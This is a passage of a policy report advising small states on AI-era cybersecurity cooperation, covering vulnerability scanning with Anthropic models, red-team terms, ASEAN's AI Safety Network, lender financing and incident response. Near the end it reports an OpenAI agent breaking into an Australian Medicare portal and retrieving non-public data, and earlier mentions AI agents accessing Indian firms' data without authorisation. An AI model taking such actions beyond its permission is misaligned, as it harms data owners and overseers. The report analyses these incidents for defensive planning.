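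A ministry can start securing its own software with models that are already on sale. Anthropic lets any customer use its public models to review code for security, look for flaws in code the customer owns and fix known problems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an indirect way to use Mythos 5, a stronger model. Since August, customers on the Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with it through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

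India tested this approach while it waited. CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff used other models to find and fix flaws. According to Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too*, Krishnan said CERT-In believed these models had about 60 to 70% of Mythos's capability. Prokerala instead reports him as saying that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing. Neither article explains how the figure was measured. It also shouldn't be too reassuring, because the flaws these models miss could include the most dangerous ones. Still, an agency that had practised on other models would be ready to use a better one when it came.

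All of this requires the source code, which the contractor may have kept. If so, the ministry has to negotiate for it before any model can help, and it should ask for the code in every new contract. The ministry may also hesitate to send sensitive code abroad. Krishnan wanted the most sensitive code processed on government premises. This is possible with an open-weight model, though such a model would probably be several months behind the best closed ones.

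### How early a warning can be

By convention, researchers who find a software flaw tell the maintainers privately and wait 90 days before publishing it. If a patch appears sooner, they wait about 45 days after that so users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this practice. An outside government normally learns of a flaw when the patch appears, by which time the company and the maintainers may have known for weeks.

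A company cannot easily share the details of an unpatched flaw with a friendly government, because every extra person who knows them could leak them. It could still give a warning without the details. For example, it might advise the government's CSIRT to keep a certain remote-access service off the internet until Thursday, or to have staff ready for an urgent update that evening. The advance notice would help because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw and exploit systems that haven't been updated.

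A CSIRT can get general news about a programme without a partnership. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) relayed Anthropic's August announcement to readers in Thailand four days after it appeared. An agreement is worth the effort only if it provides information that the CSIRT would not find by monitoring public sources.

### Why finding flaws is no longer the hard part

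After a model flags a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. The maintainers then have to design a patch. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how much of this work people still have to do. By late May, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

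In May, Anthropic could fairly reply that most of the 90 days had yet to pass. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%. By October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic another 5,500. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had been released. That is equal to about 7% of the number of flaws, though one patch can fix several.

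*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an even lower count from outside Anthropic. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could find only 217 fixes after seven months. The counts probably cover different things, since a company can repair its own systems without telling the public. But outsiders cannot check the larger number. Schneier made a similar complaint in June, that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details.

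Organisations fix flaws faster when they own the code and have staff to repair it. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in its code. Users of Claude Security, which runs on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to businesses fixing their own code.

Suppose a ministry scans its customs system with a model that reports 200 serious flaws. If the reports were as accurate as Anthropic's were for open-source software, about 181 of the flaws would be real and 125 would be serious. Allowing half a day to check each report and two days to repair and test each serious flaw, the work would take 350 engineer-days. Two engineers would need about eight months. A third engineer would cut that to a little over five months, but a faster model would make almost no difference.

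The model would also cost far less than the engineers' work. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. If the scan read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million, it would cost $3,750. The 350 days of work would cost about $60,000 at the engineers' salaries in the earlier budget. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a ministry should be wary of an offer of only free credits.

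Scanning for flaws before anyone is available to repair them can increase the danger. A list of 125 open flaws in the customs system would be very useful to an attacker, and more people have to see it each month the flaws go unrepaired. A ministry with one engineer would do better to scan the internet-facing part first and repair it before scanning the next.

### What a red-team partnership involves

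Kim had in mind red-team partnerships, which are more active than sending code to a model. In these partnerships, a company's specialists or the government's own testers attack a system, and the people who run it learn from what they see.

For a payroll system, the ministry would first make a copy of it with invented employees, and sign a document listing which machines the testers may attack, on which days and with which methods. Someone from the ministry with the authority to stop the test has to be reachable throughout. The testers then look for a way in and record every step. Afterwards they show the ministry's engineers how they attacked the system, and the engineers fix what they can. The testers then have to try again to find out whether the repairs worked.

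The government should want its engineers present during the test attack, because they learn much less from a report that arrives a month later. For example, they may see that the testers got in through a contractor's forgotten account, and then look for similar accounts in other ministries the next morning.

Governments can also help companies by having their own testers attack a model before release. The testers might try to obtain fraud scripts in Swahili or hide instructions for the model in a typical tax form. The company gets language skills that its own team lacks, and the government gets an early look at the model. This gives a small state something to trade even if few of its people are paying customers.

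AI makes the limits of a test harder to enforce. The Indian Express reports that AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI gained unauthorised access to sensitive data of Indian firms. CERT-In had already revealed this without naming the companies. A written promise to stay on the test machines is therefore not enough. The test copy of the payroll system should have no connection to the real one or to the internet. If the model has to run on the AI company's servers, engineers should allow only that connection and monitor it.

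### What three arrangements delivered

In 2024, Viet Nam and Google introduced a badge that marks official government apps. This small project needed both parties because Google controls the app store and the government knows which apps are its own. Anyone with a phone can check whether an app has the badge, but it is less clear how much fraud the badge prevents. To find out, the government would need to compare the number of fake apps and complaints before and after the badge was introduced. A CSIRT would also learn little from the project, since Google runs the store.

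CERT-In's arrangement with Anthropic is more ambitious, but its results so far are modest. The agency had asked for Mythos to find flaws in critical infrastructure such as banking and power. It is keeping its experiments small because it doesn't want to send large amounts of sensitive data to servers it doesn't control. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) says the agency will probably widen the tests gradually if they prove useful, and notes that Anthropic has not published details of the arrangement. Outsiders therefore can't tell what either side promised.

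CERT-In's caution seems reasonable. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. This doesn't mean Anthropic would pass Indian code to the agency, but a government would want a contract that rules this out before uploading the software that runs its power grid. If CERT-In and Anthropic had used their negotiations over access to settle which data could leave India, the first large test might have come sooner.

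The Tribune's *NPCI building AI platform on Claude to drive wider enterprise adoption* (2026) quotes Irina Ghose, who runs Anthropic's business in India, as saying that the National Payments Corporation of India is building an AI platform on Claude. She said that running the models on Amazon's service in India would address demands to keep data in the country. The platform may be useful to banks, but the arrangement gives India no right to a warning and commits nobody to repairing a payment system. Officials should not count this commercial relationship as security cooperation just because Anthropic also makes security tools.

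### Terms to ask for

A useful agreement is specific enough that both sides can tell a year later whether they kept it. The table gives examples, with illustrative dates and numbers, for a ministry that wants help with its payroll.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Named systems | The payroll and the staff database, with their current versions and the official responsible for each |
| Deadlines | Access by 1 March, a first test by 1 April, and a review of every serious finding within ten working days |
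| Warnings | A call to the CSIRT's duty officer within 24 hours if the company learns of an attack on a named system |
| Data limits | Invented employees only, no training of models on the ministry's code, and deletion of the code after 90 days |
| Training | Two government engineers take part in every test and run the last one themselves |
| Published results | A yearly count of flaws found, confirmed and fixed, without details that would help an attacker |

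A company will not accept every term the ministry proposes. Anthropic's programme requires the company to keep some data to detect misuse, so the ministry may have to settle for a fixed retention period and a list of who can see the data. Small states also have less to offer than India, so they might do best to insist on the warnings and the training, which require little from the company.

The agreement should bind the ministry as well. If the company has to review findings within ten days, the ministry can promise to repair serious flaws in the payroll system within thirty and publish how often it meets that deadline. This public commitment makes it harder for the finance ministry to cut the engineers' posts before the agreement ends. The two sides should also settle what happens if access ends early, since the company may have to suspend the model at short notice, as the US export-control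 directive showed in June. At a minimum, the ministry should keep its test reports and the tools its engineers built.

Some offers described as partnerships are mainly sales programmes. One sign is an agreement that measures progress in licences, logins or people trained, without identifying any system that will become safer. Another is free credits that run out after six months, with no stated price after that. The training may also cover only how to use the company's own product. If a ministry has to move its data to the company's cloud before any security work begins, leaving will be expensive whether or not that work succeeds.

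A company can profit from an arrangement that also protects people, as Google may if its app store becomes more trustworthy. So the official should ask what the ministry would still have if it cancelled the arrangement when the credits ran out. It might have a repaired payroll system and two engineers who can test the next system, or only a few hundred staff trained to use a chatbot the ministry can no longer afford.

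## Working with other governments, regional groups and lenders

Companies choose partners partly by market size, so a country like The Gambia has little to offer them. Other governments and international bodies have different reasons to help. A neighbour wants to stop an attack before it spreads across the border, and a lender wants the payment system it financed to keep working. They also ask for something in return, even if it is only time from officials who also have to protect the payroll.

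The table compares the main public channels. The staff days are illustrative and include travel, reports and preparation.

| Channel | What it can deliver | What it asks in return | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another country's cyber agency or AI institute | Training, testing methods, help during an attack, perhaps early warnings | Confidentiality, information about attacks, sometimes political support | 30 |
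| Regional incident response network | Alerts from neighbours and someone to call | Prompt reports of the country's own incidents | 20 |
| Regional AI safety network | Shared tests and model rules | Attendance and contributions to joint work | 15 |
| Development bank | Money for equipment, repairs and project staff | Repayment of loans, purchasing rules, progress reports | 60 in the first year, then 30 |
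| United Nations | Scientific reports and a say in global rules | Delegates and written submissions | 10 |
| American or Chinese initiative | Training, technology or grants | Support for that country's institutions or supply chains | 20 |

Joining all six would take 155 days in the first year. That is more than a third of the working time of two engineers, who may be the only permanent technical staff in a very small state.

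### What another government can offer

A government with its own testing institute may be able to study a model before its public release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release.

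Suppose an agency with such access told a partner country's CSIRT which kinds of system a new model attacks best. If attackers can misuse the model from the day of its release, the warning would shorten the time systems are exposed by up to a month, which was worth $200,000 for a single system in the earlier example. But American officials decide in a classified process which models the order covers, and the order's clearinghouse for software flaws is meant to work with industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The agency may therefore have the warning that a poorer country needs but no permission to share it. An official from that country should first ask a potential partner what it may legally share and how quickly.

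Training is much easier to get. ASEAN (2025) thanked the United States, in a statement on their 2025 summit, for teaching cybersecurity to staff of its secretariat and member states. ASEAN also has one cybersecurity training centre with Japan and another with Singapore, and ASEAN (2026) praised both in its leaders' statement of May. These statements are weak evidence that the courses work, because governments seldom publicly criticise training they receive for free.

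Other agreements have produced a document or a project. Britain, for example, paid for a draft AI policy in Kenya. Japan has offered Southeast Asian countries help with AI in their own languages. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* reports that Japan and Cambodia agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on a language model for Khmer. Japan and ASEAN also promised to work together on data centres, security infrastructure, training and laws against the misuse of AI.

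A Khmer model would mainly help people use AI, but Cambodia could ask for part of the project to go into safety. The people who collect Khmer text for the model could also write test questions about fraud and grade the answers at little extra cost. Japan's prime minister announced a further partnership with ASEAN in November to counter threats from AI, according to *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed* on the news aggregator Head Topics. The partnership is too recent to have produced much.

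Help from another government can also end suddenly. USAID, the main American aid agency and a funder of cybersecurity projects abroad, stopped running programmes in July 2025. Tanner and colleagues describe how the United States also moved money from its International Technology Security and Innovation Fund into a new fund. The first grants from the new fund are for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, which does not help a ministry patch its servers. A government could lose donor-paid security engineers in the middle of a repair, so it should pay its core staff itself.

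It is hard to tell how much cyber aid improves security, because donors usually report what they did rather than what changed. The World Bank does report a result in Bangladesh, how quickly the country's team resolves incidents, but that figure can't show how quickly the team would have worked without help.

A donor could learn more at little cost by drawing lots to decide which half of the ministries to train this year and which half next year, then comparing how long each half takes to install patches for serious flaws before the second half is trained. With only 20 ministries, the comparison would miss a small improvement, but an official may not care much about a programme with so little effect. It would probably detect a fall from 120 days to 40.

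### Southeast Asia's AI Safety Network

The best-known attempt at regional pooling is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration establishing it on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten states that are to implement it: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Participation is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*.

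The ASEAN AI Safety Network's tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop national and regional safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders asked ministers to decide how the network would operate and how to fund it, and that Malaysia was to bring a formal proposal to the bloc's digital ministers. The Malaysian government body MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* describes a permanent secretariat, hosted by Malaysia, that would also work with companies, universities and governments outside the region.

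Progress since then has been slow. Two days after the declaration, Gobind, the Malaysian minister who had argued for strong domestic agencies, said the network's headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early in 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). In January, after the digital ministers met in Hanoi, he was still describing what the network would do, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). The ASEAN leaders' statement in May discussed cybersecurity, digital trade and shared computing at length, but those paragraphs did not mention the network.

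AI SAFE still did not formally exist in July, nine months after the declaration, when ASEAN's secretary-general told a conference in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year". In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network, but gave no budget or number of staff and mentioned no completed work. ASEAN's leaders met again in Manila in November and adopted or noted 117 documents in three days, according to VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (2026). One was a declaration on helping small firms use AI (Asianet Newsable, *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*). As far as published accounts show, AI SAFE had by then produced little beyond its own declaration and a choice of host city.

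In July 2026 Malaysia's government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute that will test and red-team AI systems, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The same article reports that a new state body, AI Malaysia Berhad, will act as the country's "national AI Security Institute". The government will have to tell foreign partners which of the two to contact. If the safety institute gets staff soon, Laos or Cambodia might get help with a test directly from Malaysia before the regional secretariat is ready.

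ASEAN's older work on cyberattacks is further along, but has also been slow. In October 2024, the bloc launched a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore to share information among national teams. Nineteen months later, ASEAN leaders were still welcoming "progress in operationalising" it. The regional team's performance is easy to check, because a national team can record whether a warning from one member reached the others on the same day.

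ASEAN has also set up a shared computing facility that researchers in every member state can use. It delivers 4.2 petaflops, or 4,200 trillion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about one petaflop at the low precision that AI models use and about 0.07 at the high precision of many scientific simulations. The facility therefore matches about four to sixty H100s, depending on how ASEAN measured it. This is far too little to train a frontier model but enough to test many open-weight models.

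The region's banks have made more modest promises. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) reports that the national banking associations agreed in November to develop a common baseline for governing AI and to hold their workshops on digital fraud twice a year instead of once. The workshops are too infrequent to warn banks about new scams as they start, but they can still be useful if a fraud officer in Manila leaves with the phone numbers of her counterparts in Bangkok and Jakarta.

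African efforts, such as Kenya's AI safety declaration and Eswatini's standards centre, have mostly started in single countries. Neither yet gives an engineer in The Gambia an emergency contact who can be reached at any hour. In the Americas, the Organization of American States runs CSIRTAmericas, a network that government response teams use to share alerts. It covers cyberattacks in general, so its alerts can help a hospital hit by ransomware whether or not the attackers used AI.

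These cases suggest that a region can help its members sooner by adding AI threats to an existing incident network's work than by creating a new AI safety body. The evidence is limited, because AI SAFE is little more than a year old and may do more once it has a secretariat. An incident network also can't fully replace AI SAFE, since people who trace break-ins don't usually know how to test a chatbot in Khmer.

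### Loans for using AI and loans for security

Development banks can offer much more money than a safety network can, but they mostly describe it as money for using AI. The World Bank's *Data infrastructure for AI* (2026) lists four things countries need: connectivity, computing, relevant data and skills. To help provide them, the Bank supports reforms and finances data centres and cloud providers. Security is not one of the four, although the Bank names weak cybersecurity and data protection among the gaps.

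The history of Kim's department partly explains this emphasis. Patchamuthu's *IDA in Focus* traces the department, now called the Digital and AI Vertical, to a 1995 infrastructure and telecommunications unit. Because it began with telephone networks, the department naturally knows more about building systems than about defending them. The Asian Development Bank's digital strategy has a similar emphasis. The bank plans to bring governments and companies together to raise money and speed up digital projects, according to Digital Watch's *Asian Development Bank launches digital transformation strategy focused on AI and inclusion*.

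The World Bank launched its first digital strategy in October 2026. The strategy's AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative is meant to provide shared computing that countries pay for as they use it. This would suit a testing team, which may need powerful chips for only one week a year. At the prices Dias collected, the most powerful set costs about $15,000 for a week and $768,000 for a year. The team would still have to write the questions and read the answers. It should also ask which country the data will be stored in and whether the rules allow security tests, which can look like attacks to whoever runs the computers.

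The Bank also has a centre in Seoul. A small team would gain most from it if an engineer could spend a month there repairing a copy of her ministry's payroll system alongside Korean specialists. She would learn much less from a week of presentations, most of which she could watch at home.

A loan for another purpose can also pay for security. Suppose a government borrows $50 million for digital ID and payments. Setting aside 5% would give it $2.5 million, enough to pay for eight years of the five-person team in the earlier budget. The official has to ask for this while the ministry and the bank are still designing the project, because any later change would need both to agree.

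Under some loans, the bank pays an instalment only when the borrower achieves an agreed result. One instalment could depend on ministries applying patches for serious security flaws within 30 days, with an outside auditor checking the dates.

A country has to repay a loan even if the project fails, although the poorest countries can get grants or very cheap loans from the World Bank's International Development Association. Loan-funded projects also end after a few years, when the engineers will still need salaries. The government could pay a fifth of the salaries from its own budget in the first year, two fifths in the second, and so on until it pays all of them in the fifth, so that the engineers don't lose their jobs when the project closes.

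### What the United Nations has decided

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly created it as a forum for all 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

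Though large, the Geneva meeting produced few decisions. In their summary, the co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing, data, skills and institutions, and looked ahead to a second session in New York in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in February for a global AI fund with a target of $3 billion, but CADE's account of the summary mentions no pledges to any fund. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that commitments needed financing and measurable progress, according to its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Officials drawing up next year's budget should therefore not count on UN money yet.

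Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group consulted during the preparations to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. In practice the two overlap, since teaching an engineer to install patches builds capacity and improves safety. The label still matters when donors allocate money, because funding for "capacity" can also go to a data centre that has no staff to secure it.

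The UN's scientific panel is more immediately useful. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa. In their first report, they estimated that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together roughly 10%. They also found that the software tasks AI agents can complete double in length or difficulty every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they did not want to politicise the evidence.

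A small team can read the panel's reports without sending anyone to Geneva. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more dialogue. Some of the specialists Tanner and colleagues convened in July saw the Geneva dialogue as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI rules, while others found the discussion too abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also consider the dialogue a rare opportunity, as other routes for international cooperation are shrinking.

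Some governments want the UN to go further. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wants every country to build a minimum safety infrastructure, with Singapore's institute as a model. He also wants countries to report AI incidents to one another under a standing arrangement.

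At the same conference, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, rejected the idea of handing cybersecurity to slow international institutions. He is right that a UN committee can't help a ministry that has to fix a flaw by the evening. But a treaty could settle beforehand who has to warn whom. Small states would probably benefit most from such a rule, because they are least able to negotiate the same promise by themselves.

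### The American and Chinese offers

China is offering developing countries membership of a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be there. Chinese officials also published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance. In November, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that China had agreed to transfer AI technology to Malaysia and other ASEAN states and provide them with more training, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيس وزراء ماليزيا*. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia also wants ASEAN and China to cooperate on regulatory safeguards.

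The United States mainly offers other countries a place in a supply chain. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The initiative's founding declaration is not binding, and its 24 signatories include Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. In July the State Department invited applications for three grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that verifies and speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports. The United States also adopted principles with ASEAN in November to fight online scams.

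Both countries have their own interests in these arrangements. China would gain influence over global AI rules through an organisation it proposed and hosts, and its companies would probably gain customers. The United States would get more secure supplies of minerals and chips, and buyers for American technology. President Trump told ASEAN's leaders in Manila that the United States was far ahead of everyone else and meant to stay there. Neither has much reason to help another country catch up completely, but both have a reason to keep their partners' networks working.

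For a ministry, the more practical problem is that the offers contain little of what a CSIRT needs. A grant to track shipments does not pay for patches, and "technology transfer" could mean a working security tool or just a discount on a chatbot. An official could ask both governments for the same thing, such as a warning within 24 hours of an attack on a named system. The same limits on what data may leave the country should also apply to both, since either government's intelligence services might want a map of the treasury's network.

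A country does not always have to choose between China and the United States. At the November meetings in Manila, Anwar announced the Chinese offer of training on a Monday, and ASEAN adopted the scam principles with the United States the next day. Accepting help from both may become harder if either power makes its help conditional on refusing the other's, so a government should check each agreement for such a clause before signing.

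### How cooperation fails

Governments can sign a declaration quickly without budgeting for the staff to carry it out. An official can spot this early by asking for the director's name, the first-year budget and the date of the first piece of work. If nobody can answer after six months, the official can stop sending staff to the meetings until someone can. Judging by its sponsors' public statements, AI SAFE could not have passed this test in its first nine months.

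Each donor organises its own workshops, which can take up a lot of staff time and repeat the same material. If five donors each hold two workshops a year, and a ministry sends two people to each one for five days, including travel, the ministry loses 100 working days, nearly half of one person's year. Attendance lists and slides can show where the same officials have been taught the same topic repeatedly, such as an introduction to phishing. The CSIRT could publish a list of what its staff already know and ask each donor to teach something else. It could also ask donors to send a trainer to the country, so that ten people can learn for the price of one flight.

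A large number of trainees can hide the same weakness in a training programme. A programme supported by Google's charitable arm has trained over 100,000 people in AI across Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). But the accompanying research still found a consistent gap between how much students, teachers and parents use AI and how well prepared they are. The programme may have helped its students considerably, but the number trained doesn't show whether it did.

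Good training can also fail when the people who received it leave, because a ministry may be left with nobody who can run the tools the course covered. If a donor trains 12 engineers and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, about five are left after three years. The ministry can reduce this loss by training people in pairs and having them write instructions for their colleagues soon after the course. A modest pay rise after the course may also cost less than training a replacement.

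### Choosing two or three channels

A team can begin by deciding how much time it can spare for foreign partners. If the five-person team reserves a tenth of its working year, it has about 110 person-days. It should spend the first 20 on the regional incident response network, or on a direct arrangement with a neighbour's CSIRT if the region has no network, because warnings lose their value quickly. Another 60 can go to working with a development bank that is already financing a system the team has to protect. The remaining 30 are enough for one foreign government that can provide something the other two partners can't, such as early warnings about new models or help with testing in a local language.

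A team of two engineers would have only 44 days, so it should join the response network and let the finance ministry handle most of the lender's paperwork. Diplomats can attend UN and regional meetings and forward the reports. After a year, the team should drop any partner that has not given it a warning it used, helped it repair a system or taught it to run a test alone.

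## Preparing to handle incidents with foreign partners

Even good partners can't prevent every break-in. After one, a ministry may have only hours to shut down its own services, reach a foreign company's security team at night and give outside specialists access to its computers. A 2022 break-in proved very expensive for Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country, in the first hours and over the following weeks.

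### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

In April 2022 Conti, a Russian criminal gang, attacked Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance and stole citizens' tax returns and sensitive company information. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, reports that Conti demanded $20 million not to release the data. Security Magazine's *Costa Rica in crisis after Conti ransomware attack* gives $10 million, which may have been an earlier demand. A second gang, Hive, allegedly asked for $5 million in bitcoin to restore operations at the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The government refused to pay.

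It had to shut down the computer systems for declaring taxes and controlling imports and exports. CCDCOE puts the resulting loss at about $125 million in the first 48 hours. The effects lasted until the end of June, more than two months after the attack began.

Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security, resilience* reports an estimate by World Bank experts that the total loss was about 2.4% of GDP, but doesn't explain how they reached it. Costa Rica's GDP was about $69 billion in 2022, so 2.4% is roughly $1.7 billion. At the rate of the first 48 hours, the country would have lost that much in about 27 days. The disruption lasted longer, so the estimate is plausible if the daily loss fell as offices found ways to work on paper. But customs duty paid three weeks late only delays the government's income, and if the experts counted such payments as losses, the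 true figure is lower. A finance minister can plan around 2.4% as a bad case but can't treat it as a measured result.

President Rodrigo Chaves, who had just taken office, declared a national emergency. Reed (2022), writing on an IBM blog, explains that Costa Rica usually reserves this measure for natural disasters, and that Chaves used it so the government could react more decisively. The US State Department offered $10 million for information about Conti's leaders and $5 million for information leading to arrests. Such rewards may help catch criminals, but they don't restore customs systems. In March 2023, almost a year after the first attack, the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences. That money could help against future attacks, but it came far too late to help importers in 2022.

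Conti, an ordinary ransomware gang, attacked Costa Rica without AI, months before ChatGPT existed. The gang had hit over 1,000 targets and collected more than $150 million in two years, according to FBI estimates in the NZ Herald. The case is still useful because recovery requires much the same work however the attackers got in. Someone has to decide what to shut down, find a clean backup and bring in specialists. An AI agent can make recovery harder, because the company that runs it may have the only good record of what it did.

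### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, told an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

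This happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the delay from 18 June. The table uses Australian time, so it gives the delay as 83 days.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
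| Until staff saw the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Until they took the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

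Australia's close relations with OpenAI did not bring an earlier warning. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI had known of the break-in for weeks. Kim's advice to work closely with companies is therefore incomplete, because a government can have access to a company's leaders and still not hear from its security team.

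Even Australia depended on OpenAI's notice. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, yet Kwon agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the email. This supports the weaker reading of Kim's argument, that a country falls behind without outside help. But Kwon also called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system. If Services Australia had retired it earlier, it might have avoided both the break-in and the need for a warning.

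### What a state with less leverage could expect

Once Australia learned of the incident, its prime minister complained directly to Altman, OpenAI apologised, and Kwon flew in from the United States to answer questions. The parliamentary inquiry went on to recommend placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A country can't set that condition if no company wants to train a model there.

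A company might still notify a poorer state of an incident. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend. But *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify. A state that was notified would probably have to rely on the company's account of what the agent did. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for such incidents, more than the five-person team in the earlier budget costs in a year.

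Australia may make this easier for other countries. Its government has accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and plans to introduce a law in 2027, with a regulator that can penalise companies. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date. If Australia passes a law with a reporting deadline, a smaller country could ask companies to meet the same deadline using the same form. Companies would have little extra work to do and would find a refusal awkward to explain.

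### The preparation, in order

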